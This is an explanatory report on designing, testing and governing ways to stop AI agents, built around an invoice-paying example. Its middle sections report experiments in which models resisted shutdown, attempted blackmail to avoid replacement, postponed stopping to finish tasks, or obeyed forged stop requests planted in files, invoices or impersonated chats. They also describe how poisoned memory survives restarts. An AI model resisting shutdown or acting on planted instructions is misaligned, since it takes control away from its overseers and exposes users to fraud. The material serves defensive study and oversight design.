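The same method can stop an agent automatically when it loses contact with the people or software supervising it. Perez describes a similar rule in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. A train driver had to stop after running over a detonator, a small explosive charge clipped to the rail, and if no further signal followed, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal. The invoice company's payment program could likewise send payments only while it receives a regular signal from the monitoring software, so payments would stop if the monitor crashed or an agent switched it off.

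An automatic stop is appropriate here because most suppliers can wait a few hours. An agent that controls the pumps in a water system should not simply stop when it loses contact, because people need the water. Its software could hand the pumps over to a conventional controller with fixed settings.

### Fallbacks

A fallback keeps essential work going after the agent stops. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI-related interruption. For example, hospitals might have to keep triaging patients, banks authorising payments and utilities supplying water. He found no such duty in existing business continuity law or AI rules.

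A minimum service is more realistic than full service, but the company has to check that it can provide even the minimum. A clerk who pays 120 invoices in a shift covers one-twelfth of the 1,440 that arrive each day, so the fallback works only if no more than one invoice in 12 is urgent.

The clerk also needs records that the agent couldn't have changed. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them. Otherwise, a clerk who takes over after a fault may pay invoices using a supplier list that the agent has corrupted.

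Perez also suggests delaying when an action becomes final. For example, a bank could hold a transfer before settling it, or a database could keep deleted files recoverable. A delay can reduce the invoice company's losses more than a faster stop can. If its payment program held every payment for two hours before sending it, the company could cancel the held payments and recall any sent in the previous 30 minutes. The unrecovered loss would fall from $9,000 to nothing for a two-hour fault, and from $60,000 to $48,000 for an overnight fault of ten and a half hours.

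Few invoices fall due within two hours, so the delay would rarely make a payment late, and a clerk could release urgent payments early. Perez would delay only actions that could do enough harm to justify the wait, and would make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

### Conditions for a restart

Aviation regulators have had to decide when a grounded fleet may return to service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes. It lifted the ban in November 2020, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. It also grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents in January 2013, and allowed flights to resume once operators had modified the battery system. In both cases the FAA required proof that the risk was gone. Perez points out that it neither set a return date nor waited for the accident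 investigation to finish.

This precedent is useful because people may never be able to explain why a model produced a particular output. The invoice company could restart its agent without a full explanation if it could show that the payment program now blocks the error. That argument is weaker after an attack, because blocking one route doesn't show that the attacker has no others.

Restarting from saved files can also bring the problem back. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes how an attacker can plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory or in the documents it searches, where they survive from one session to the next. After a suspected hijacking, the company should rebuild the agent from a clean copy and issue new credentials. It should examine the old memory separately and restore only what it has checked.

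Before restarting the agent, staff should also run the invoices that caused the fault through the sandbox and confirm that the monitors, logs and stop mechanisms work. The company can then restart the agent in the same stages as its first deployment.

The backlog is also a hazard. Suppose 600 invoices arrive during a ten-hour halt and a clerk pays 120 of them by hand, leaving 480. The cap of $180,000 an hour lets the agent make 90 payments an hour, but 60 new invoices arrive each hour, so it needs 16 hours to catch up. If nobody has recorded the clerk's payments in the payment program, its check for repeated invoice numbers will miss them, and the agent may pay the same $240,000 again.

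### Drills and stopping times

Staff rehearse a shutdown to find out whether it works. They can practise the full sequence in the sandbox, but they should also occasionally stop the real agent, because the sandbox may not reproduce the bank's delays or a forgotten scheduled job. A 20-minute live drill delays about 20 payments. Some drills should take place at night with whoever is on call.

Familiarity may also make people quicker to act. In the fatal escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, no rider pressed the emergency button in more than 20 minutes. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes, though two incidents are too few to show that the campaign was the reason.

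Each drill should measure how long the agent takes to stop. Dehghantanha includes "Time-to-Contain" among the proposed measures of an agent's security. Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI, as Perez describes it, requires developers to record how long a rollback, or switching off a feature, takes to reach every endpoint. For the invoice agent, the measured time should run from the alarm to the last payment in the bank's records, because the agent's control screen may show that it has stopped before the payments have ended.

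The slowest drill is often more informative than the average. Suppose four drills take 3, 4, 4 and 17 minutes, and the last is slow because the night clerk's password has expired. If the business loses $100 a minute during a stop, the average of seven minutes suggests a loss of $700, but the loss would be $1,700 if the password had expired again.

A short run of successful shutdown drills, like a short run of clean sandbox tests, is weak evidence of reliability. By the same calculation, a shutdown mechanism that works ten times in a row could still have a failure rate of about 26%.

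The company has to repeat its drills because the system around the agent changes. Carlucci and colleagues examined how ordinary variations in daily work can gradually weaken safeguards and make them less independent of one another. An engineer at the invoice company might move the payment block and the credential controls to the same server to simplify maintenance. Both would still work in a routine test, but a single crash could disable them together. A drill that takes that server offline would expose the problem.

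Organisations don't always act on what they learn. In 2023, about 100 passengers left a London Underground train at Clapham Common station by themselves, ten years after the similar evacuation at Holland Park. Investigators thought a possible underlying factor was that the operator had not applied the lessons from Holland Park. The invoice company can reduce this risk by giving a named person a deadline to fix each fault found in a drill, and then repeating that part of the drill.

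## Can an agent be relied on to stop when told?

In a drill, staff could also tell the agent to stop and see what it does. Current models usually comply, but less reliably when they can't verify who is asking. Some also stop for strangers. A company therefore has to decide how much of a shutdown should depend on the agent's cooperation.

### Why a goal can favour staying on

An agent can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) traces this argument to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, which used a chess program as an example. A program whose only goal is to win can't win after someone turns it off, so staying on serves the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals can favour the same intermediate steps. If the invoice agent's only goal is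 to clear the backlog, any halt works against that goal, even one a clerk orders because payments are going to the wrong accounts.

Chin points out that an agent that gave up at the first obstacle couldn't finish a long task, but that a very persistent one may treat a stop order as another obstacle. Palisade Research, an independent AI research lab, has suggested that training may contribute to this behaviour. Developers often reward a model for the correct final answer to a maths or coding problem, which may teach it to work around whatever is in the way.

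The argument shows that staying on is useful for many goals, but an agent may have several goals at once. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that some of these goals, such as respecting people's wishes, may favour shutting down. An invoice agent that also aims to pay only the correct accounts would have a reason to accept the clerk's order.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to show that aversion to shutdown is likely, not just possible. They assume that training settles an agent's behaviour only in situations it has met, and that the agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. For any set of rewards that favours shutting down in a new situation, there is then an equally likely set that favours staying on, provided the agent values future rewards almost as highly as immediate ones. The second set comes from swapping the reward for being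 off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. With nine such states, the chance that the agent favours shutting down is at most about one in ten.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained models apply what they have learned to similar situations. A model that has learned to honour requests to stop one kind of task will probably honour them for another. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, arguing that even if most possible goals would favour a behaviour, this is little evidence that a particular agent will behave that way.

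### Learning from interruptions

Interruptions can also change what an agent learns. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test problems for learning agents, describes an agent that receives no reward after a shutdown. This agent gets a higher return by preventing the shutdown if it expects its total future reward to be positive, and by switching itself off if it expects that total to be negative.

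Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how to design agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. In their approach, a person interrupts an agent by temporarily overriding its actions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that they consider an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the best way to do the uninterrupted task despite the interruptions.

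Whether an agent learns to avoid interruption depends on its learning algorithm. Suppose an agent can work by day, for a reward of 10 if nobody interferes, or by night, for a reward of 7. Half the time it works by day, staff override it and make it pause, for a reward of 0. Q-learning values each choice by the best action that could follow, so the agent still values daytime work at 10 and keeps choosing it. Sarsa uses the action that did follow, including the forced pauses, so the agent values daytime work at an average of 5 and learns to work at night, when nobody interrupts it.

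Orseau and Armstrong found that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the agent keeps exploring enough. Sarsa and policy gradient methods are not, although a simple change can sometimes fix them. Much of the reinforcement learning that developers use on language models belongs to the policy gradient family, so the finding matters for current agents. Even with the fix, the result covers only how interruptions affect what an agent learns, and doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey a typed request to stop.

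### The off-switch game

Uncertainty can give an agent a reason to accept an off switch, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In the game, a robot tries to serve a person's preferences but doesn't fully know them. It can bypass the person and act, switch itself off, or defer to the person. Suppose the proposed action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. The average values are:

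- **Act:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8
- **Switch off:** 0
- **Defer to a person who knows the value:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person allows the action if it helps and stops it if it would do harm. Its advantage over acting is 3.2, the average harm the person prevents.

A person who sometimes makes mistakes prevents less harm and blocks some useful actions. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 9.2*e*. That falls below 2.8 when *e* exceeds about 35%, so the robot does better by ignoring the person.

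A confident robot tolerates far fewer mistakes. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, it does better by ignoring anyone who errs more than 0.8% of the time. If it is completely sure, it gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that a robot facing a fully rational person never disables the switch, but one facing a fallible person leaves it alone only if the robot is uncertain. The invoice agent might be as confident about a misread account number as about a correct one, and would then have no reason to let a person correct it.

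*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot can also be so uncertain, and defer so often, that it is too inefficient to be useful. In the paper's example, deferring stops being worthwhile if the value of the person's time spent on each decision is more than 3.2.

The person may also know less than the robot. If the person knows only the odds, they will approve the action every time, so deferring is worth the same 2.8 as acting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) found that giving more information to either side can make the AI defer either more or less. The whole argument also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the person, and a robot with some other goal would not have this reason to value the person's judgement.

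### The cost of indifference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers agents more generally. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's theorem, as Thorstad explains it, relies on six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning. Under these assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the press if it expects a better result from staying on, and will try to cause it if it expects a worse one. Only an agent with no preference either way will leave the button alone. Competent agents usually have a preference, because they can achieve more with more time.

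One proposed solution is to train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, while still preferring better results among runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents scored close to the maximum for both neutrality and usefulness, but the usefulness score compared each run only with the best possible run of the same length.

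Thorstad argues that this measure hides a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before it shuts down, or nine if it first presses a button that delays the shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects nine. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages five, yet both get a perfect usefulness score. Neutrality also doesn't eliminate delay in this example.

He also questions whether the sacrifice is necessary. Thornley's theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that respects people's wishes might prefer to continue in general but stop when asked. Experiments are needed to test whether current models behave this way.

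### Maths problems and staged dilemmas

Schlatter and colleagues, of Palisade Research, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

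Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Sources disagree about how Grok 4 responded to the strongest instruction, which put shutdown above everything else. Thorstad reports that its rate fell to 2%, while Chin reports that it remained at about 90%.

The original setup gave the models conflicting instructions, since they had a task to finish and no indication that the shutdown mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found that resistance in three leading models disappeared when the prompt explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the prompt said that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. But Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again.

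Anthropic's best-known test is more contrived. Researchers placed 16 models in a simulated company, where emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. They removed the less harmful options, and several models attempted blackmail. Chin notes that Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in real use and that its more recent models score at or near zero on the test. But Claude attempted blackmail more often when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real, so an obviously artificial test can underestimate a problem as well as exaggerate it.

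*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in more ordinary situations, such as a hospital assistant with a queue of patient records to summarise, using a benchmark called IMPRESS. In scenarios that involved a threat of shutdown or restriction, the agents took a risky action, such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data, 15.8% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often agents refused to shut down. It was lower than the 20.9% average for all scenarios and the 26.0% for scenarios that tempted the agent to take a shortcut. Blackmail was very rare, at 0.3%. But a language model wrote the scenarios, and each contained an opportunity to misbehave, so these percentages don't show how often agents misbehave in actual use.

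### Tests of 2026 models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that can use almost any recorded task. The test cuts a recording of an agent's work at a chosen point, inserts a request to stop, and records how a model responds. The model can check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator. The recordings came from two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions.

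Seven models went through 63,000 trials. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench. The table compares the models on Terminal-Bench. The last two columns come from runs without the signature check, and the last shows how often a model wrongly obeyed a stop request that the researchers had hidden in a file or query result.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Obeyed a planted request |
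|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without a way to verify requests, the models tended either to obey planted requests or to ignore real ones. Gemini rarely ignored a real request but obeyed most of the planted ones, while Qwen ignored every planted request and almost half of the real ones. When Fable 5 could verify requests, its failure rate fell from 23% to zero. Being able to verify requests didn't help every model, and many of Qwen's failures came from calling a request suspicious without checking it.

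Agents that verified a request to stop didn't always comply either. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these may have been mistakes in selecting an option, since in 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures the agent agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. In others, the agent put the task first or said that it had nearly finished. Kimi received a warning about its computing budget with an instruction to stop, but hurried to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

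The failure rate also depended on how the request was worded. In all three settings, it was lowest when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. On SWE-chat, it was highest, at 2.7%, for the direct message "Stop now, please".

When several agents have to stop, a failure rate of a few per cent per agent means a higher chance that at least one continues. If each of the invoice company's four agents ignored a request to stop 3.6% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would continue after about 14% of such requests. The real figure for paying invoices could be higher or lower, because Biyani and colleagues tested only software tasks.

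### What the experiments leave open

Nobody has measured how often agents in everyday use ignore a genuine order to stop. In Biyani and colleagues' trials, the models only proposed actions, and no running process had to shut down. The trials also didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent people from sending a request to stop, or how an agent would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal in training.

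A failure to stop doesn't reveal a motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a test in which a small model chose between continuing and stopping, and notes that choosing to continue didn't show that the model had a goal of preserving itself. An agent may continue because it misreads the request, doubts its source or gives too much weight to the task.

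The objection about contrived tasks applies less to the SWE-chat results. Two AI models acting as judges estimated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. With the stop request included, the SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79 on average, about the same as transcripts of real use (0.81). Transcripts from the two benchmarks scored above 0.94. The judges weren't the models under test, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests the failures aren't confined to obviously artificial situations.

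An agent that keeps paying the wrong accounts after a clerk tells it to stop costs the company as much whether it doubts the clerk's message or is protecting itself, so the company doesn't need to know which. The reason matters more to developers, who might fix a misunderstanding with clearer instructions but would need to change the training of a model with a harmful goal.

### Stopping for an impostor

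An agent that readily obeys requests to stop can be easy for outsiders to disable. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers tried to break AI agents running in a live laboratory environment. The agents had their own email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the account's permanent user ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation. It accepted the display name as proof of identity and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete its files and reassign administrative access. The evidence for the shutdown is less clear than for the deletions, because the case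 summary lists it as completed but a screenshot caption describes the agent as only beginning to prepare it.

Storing the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions would partly solve the problem on Discord. Shapira and colleagues point out that this is harder for an agent that works across several services, some of which may have no reliable way to identify people. Any agent that trusts a displayed identity can be tricked in the same way.

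In another case, the outsider didn't need to impersonate anyone. He was a researcher who complained, with justification, that the same agent had published his name without consent, and he rejected each remedy it offered as inadequate. The agent eventually agreed to leave the server and stopped serving other users, but it agreed to stay as soon as its real owner intervened.

At the invoice company, a fraudster could hide a forged stop command in the text of an invoice. The fraudster might then use the agent's halt to persuade a hurried clerk to pay a false invoice by hand.

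### Taking the decision away from the model

Both failures are less serious if ordinary software decides whether a stop order is valid and carries it out. An authorised person signs the command with a digital key, and the payment program checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the program blocks payments and staff continue with the planned shutdown. A stop order in an invoice or an email has no valid signature, so the program ignores it. If the agent halts anyway, the program alerts a clerk.

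The software has to enforce the stop because an agent can say it has finished and still continue. During the argument over the published name, the agent in Shapira and colleagues' study said more than a dozen times that it was done responding. It replied again whenever someone new addressed it because it could not block incoming messages.

Staff can still ask the agent to stop. A cooperative agent might leave its work in better order and list any unfinished payments, which the clerk can check against the bank's records. But staff should block payments before asking, and no later step should depend on the agent's reply.

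Monitors should watch for any activity after a stop order as well as for explicit refusals. On the two benchmarks, most of the agents that failed to comply issued their next command without explicitly refusing or asking for a delay.

The company can test for both kinds of mistake in its sandbox by sending genuine stop orders at different points in a payment run and hiding forged ones in sample invoices. As with the shutdown drills, a few successes are weak evidence of reliability. The company should also repeat the tests with each new model, since a replacement that pays invoices more accurately may be worse at recognising whose orders to follow.

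## Who may stop an agent, and on what evidence?

If the payment program accepts only signed stop orders, the company must decide who gets a signing key and what they must know before using it. Perez argues that any rule about stopping a dangerous system must settle four questions. The table gives his answers for an escalator, a chemical plant and an AI agent. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent, such as the invoice company.

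| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people halt? | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | The process, but only in a fixed order | Separate parts, at several sites |
| Who may halt it? | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | The developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator, each for its own part |
| What evidence suffices? | A hazard that people can see | A measurement that crosses a preset threshold | Largely whatever the company responsible considers enough |
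| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | That of certified experts and officials | No settled answer, because developer, deployer and user each know only part |

On an escalator, one person can see the hazard, judge it and press the button. Larger systems divide these tasks among people. If a passenger pulls the alarm on a modern train between stations, the train keeps moving, and the driver decides whether to stop immediately or at the next platform, where people can get off safely. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant, California divided the tasks at oil refineries too. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

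The invoice company could copy the refinery rule. A supplier with a missing payment, or a colleague who notices an odd account, would report it to the on-call clerk, who could halt the agent without asking a manager. For a fault found after 90 minutes, this would remove the 25-minute wait for a manager's decision and cut the unrecovered loss from $9,000 to $6,500, which is five times the saving from an instant stop.

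### No single party controls the whole agent

The model's developer, the invoice company, the cloud provider and the bank can each intervene, but none of them has all the evidence. The developer can refuse the company's requests but can't tell a correct payment from a wrong one or recall money. The company has the invoices and can block payments, but it can't inspect the model's internal activity. The cloud provider can switch off the servers it rents out but knows little about the work they do. The bank can freeze the account and has a record of every payment, but it has no invoices to compare the payments with.

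Perez calls this a mismatch between existing legal powers and the way agents are built. Whoever has the legal authority to stop an agent may lack the technical means. The person who notices the danger may have neither, and the business that profits from the agent may have little reason to stop it. The problem can also arise at a single site. If cancelling the bank credential takes both the finance manager's approval and an outside contractor's password, neither person can stop the agent that way alone.

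### How likely must a fault be?

A halt has a cost even when the agent is working correctly. Suppose it costs the invoice company $400 an hour in late fees and clerks' time. Letting a faulty agent run costs $6,000 an hour. If *p* is the probability that the agent is faulty, letting it run costs an average of $6,000 × *p* an hour, so the company should halt the agent when:

*p* > cost of halting ÷ loss avoided = $400 ÷ $6,000 = 6.7%

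By the earlier calculation, the chance of a fault is 4.8% after one alarm and about 20% after three alarms in an hour. Letting the agent run therefore costs an average of $288 an hour after one alarm, which is less than the cost of halting it. After three alarms, the average rises to about $1,200 an hour, which is more than the cost of halting the agent and so justifies a halt.

The threshold rises with the cost of halting. At night, when no supplier expects money before morning, a halt might cost only $100 an hour. The threshold is then 1.7%, and a single alarm is enough to justify a halt. On a day when many invoices fall due, a halt might cost $1,500 an hour, which raises the threshold to 25%, and even three alarms are not quite enough.

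A single alarm can also indicate a higher chance of a fault just after the company installs a new model. The 4.8% figure assumes that the agent is faulty one day in 100. After the installation, one day in ten may be more realistic, which raises the chance to 35%. A fixed rule such as "halt after three alarms" is easy to follow at 3 a.m., but the company should require fewer alarms in the first weeks after any change.

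### When the harm is irreversible

The loss in this calculation is the money the company can't recover. If the recipients returned 90% of the misdirected money, a fault would cost only $600 an hour and the threshold would rise to 67%. If a hijacked agent could instead irreversibly transfer $3 million within an hour, the threshold would fall to about one in 7,500.

Waiting for better evidence is also riskier when the harm is permanent. A company can restart an agent an hour after halting it by mistake, but it can't undo the loss if it waits too long. If a single loss could bankrupt the company, it should halt the agent at an even lower probability than the formula gives, because averages are a poor guide when savings on other days would come too late.

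Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on early evidence in March 2019, within days of the second crash and before anyone had established the cause. China acted on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

However, very low thresholds are hard to apply. The invoice company would need about 3,000 clean test payments to show that an error rate is below 0.1%, so it could hardly show that the chance of a hijacking is below one in 7,500. If it took the threshold literally, it might never run the agent. It can solve this by limiting the possible loss in advance. The cap of $180,000 an hour raises the threshold to 0.22%. That is still low, but a company could plausibly keep the chance of a hijacking below it with narrow permissions and a second check on large payments.

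The formula is also a less clear guide when halting is itself dangerous. For an agent that controls water pumps, both the harm from halting and the harm avoided could include deaths, so the operator needs a fallback ready.

### Why people leave a stop unused

People often fail to stop something even when they have a clear reason and the means to do so. In the fatal escalator accident near Boston, riders did not use the stop button, although it had the legally required markings and signs. Perez notes that some riders were willing to help, and two pulled briefly at the trapped man before moving on. The first call for help came after about 20 minutes, and a transit employee finally stopped the escalator.

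Trained professionals with explicit rules can fail in the same way. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing and try again if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project which found that pilots did so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the flights that continued presumably landed safely, which may have taught the pilots that continuing works.

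The invoice company's clerk could learn the same lesson. If the clerk halts the agent whenever the chance of a fault is 20%, four out of five halts will be unnecessary. The clerk will have to explain each of these to annoyed colleagues, and nobody will notice the losses that the justified halts prevented. The manager should tell the clerk in advance that most halts will be false alarms and that the company accepts the cost. Otherwise, the clerk will wait until the chance of a fault is far above the 6.7% threshold.

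Blame for an automated system can also fall on someone who doesn't really control it. Legal scholars call such a person a "liability sponge". An example is a night clerk who has to watch 60 payments an hour but needs a manager's permission to stop them.

Organisations sometimes hide a stop button because they fear misuse. Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicise the stop buttons on its escalators, in case pranksters pressed them and made riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider. Such misuse does happen. The British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. A 19-minute halt would cost the invoice company about $125, so it can afford to let several employees stop the agent.

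### Automatic stops and human decisions

An automatic stop takes effect immediately, while a person may take time to decide or hesitate for fear of blame. Suppose three alarms halt the invoice agent while a manager spends 25 minutes deciding what to do. The halt costs $167, but if the chance of a fault is 20%, it avoids an average loss of $500, so the company gains by halting the agent before the manager decides.

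However, software can act only on what it measures. If it has no record that two suppliers have merged, it may halt the agent every time their names don't match. Outsiders can also exploit a predictable rule. If two held payments in an hour halt the agent, anyone who knows this can stop it by emailing two false invoices.

People can investigate such cases, but their judgement is unreliable too. They sometimes defer to a computer that is wrong, or override one that is right, an error researchers call algorithm aversion. Perez cites a study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, which concluded that the policies make these systems seem legitimate by relying on checks that people can't perform.

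Perez suggests that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself before calling a person. This design suits the invoice agent, because a short halt does little harm and is easy to reverse. Software could halt the agent, and a person would decide whether to restart it. The clerk should still be able to stop it by hand, because an automatic stop can fail, as one did at OpenAI in September 2026.

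Aviation combines the two in other ways. The industry responded to the 3% figure with automated warnings that are hard to ignore but leave the decision to the pilot. Some flight-control systems go further and can override the crew to keep the aircraft within safe limits.

### Laws and bills on stopping AI

Lawmakers have focused more on whether an agent has a stop mechanism than on how people should use it. The table lists the main laws and proposals, with their status in autumn 2026.

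| Measure | Main provision on stopping | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it | In law; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | A deployer must suspend a high-risk system that may present a risk | Same dates |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Emergency shutdown of "intelligent information services" at a government agency's request | In law |
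| California SB 1047 | Developers of certain powerful models must be able to shut them down fully | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security may order a slowdown or shutdown | In the House since 23 July 2026; not law |
| US AI Emergency Button Act | Developers must install a kill switch and decide when to use it | A senator blocked its fast track on 16 September 2026; not law |
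| US Stop Rogue AI Act | National standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents | Two lawmakers introduced it in September 2026; not law |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | State officials may order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Need legislation |

### Europe and South Korea

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act covers the "stop" button. The provider must build in a way to halt the system, and the deployer must ensure that people oversee it in practice. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt, what evidence they need or when the system may resume. Article 26(5) comes closer to setting a trigger, because it applies when a deployer has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk, but the deployer makes that judgement about its own system.

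Neither article would necessarily apply to the invoice agent. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and eight areas of use, such as education and the administration of justice. Paying a company's suppliers probably falls outside it. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that national authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, which could delay intervention when an agent causes harm.

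Unlike the two EU articles, South Korea's provision gives a public body a role in starting a shutdown. Perez notes that it works only when an agency makes a request, so it doesn't help a company or bystander who notices a problem first.

### Bills in the US Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed of the three federal bills. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a requirement that developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

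According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. Possible triggers for an order include a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first have a company disable one capability or limit access.

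The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had acted. Officials could then verify this by audit or inspection. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the maximum fines at $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company that only just met the revenue test, 25 days of fines at the higher rate could equal a year's revenue from the system.

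The bill therefore addresses all four of Perez's questions at least in part, although some of its terms are broad. The Straits Times' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* reports that a "loss-of-control scenario" means a risky action that the developer didn't intend. Many serious software faults would fit that description. The trigger for concealed actions, by contrast, is hard to apply, because a system that hides its actions successfully leaves officials no evidence to act on.

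The AI Emergency Button Act would leave the kill switch with the companies. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy sought to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul objected that the mandate was so open-ended that it could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay.

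The Stop Rogue AI Act is closest to the invoice company's situation. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes it as a bipartisan bill to set national standards for agents that operate inside government and corporate networks. A standard for finding and stopping such agents could help a company that has lost track of its own agents, even if the standard gave no official the power to order them stopped.

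None of these bills seemed close to passing. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for voting on Kennedy's bill or two other AI bills. In early October, Perez found that Congress had still not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI.

### California's proposal

Newsom returned to the idea of a shutdown requirement two years after he vetoed SB 1047. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that his order of 18 September 2026 gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. The order didn't require anyone to install a kill switch.

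They met the deadline, and their recommendations went beyond a shutdown switch that companies control. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists mandatory safety standards, independent testing, verified shutdown procedures and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

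UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that state officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model before issuing an emergency order. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

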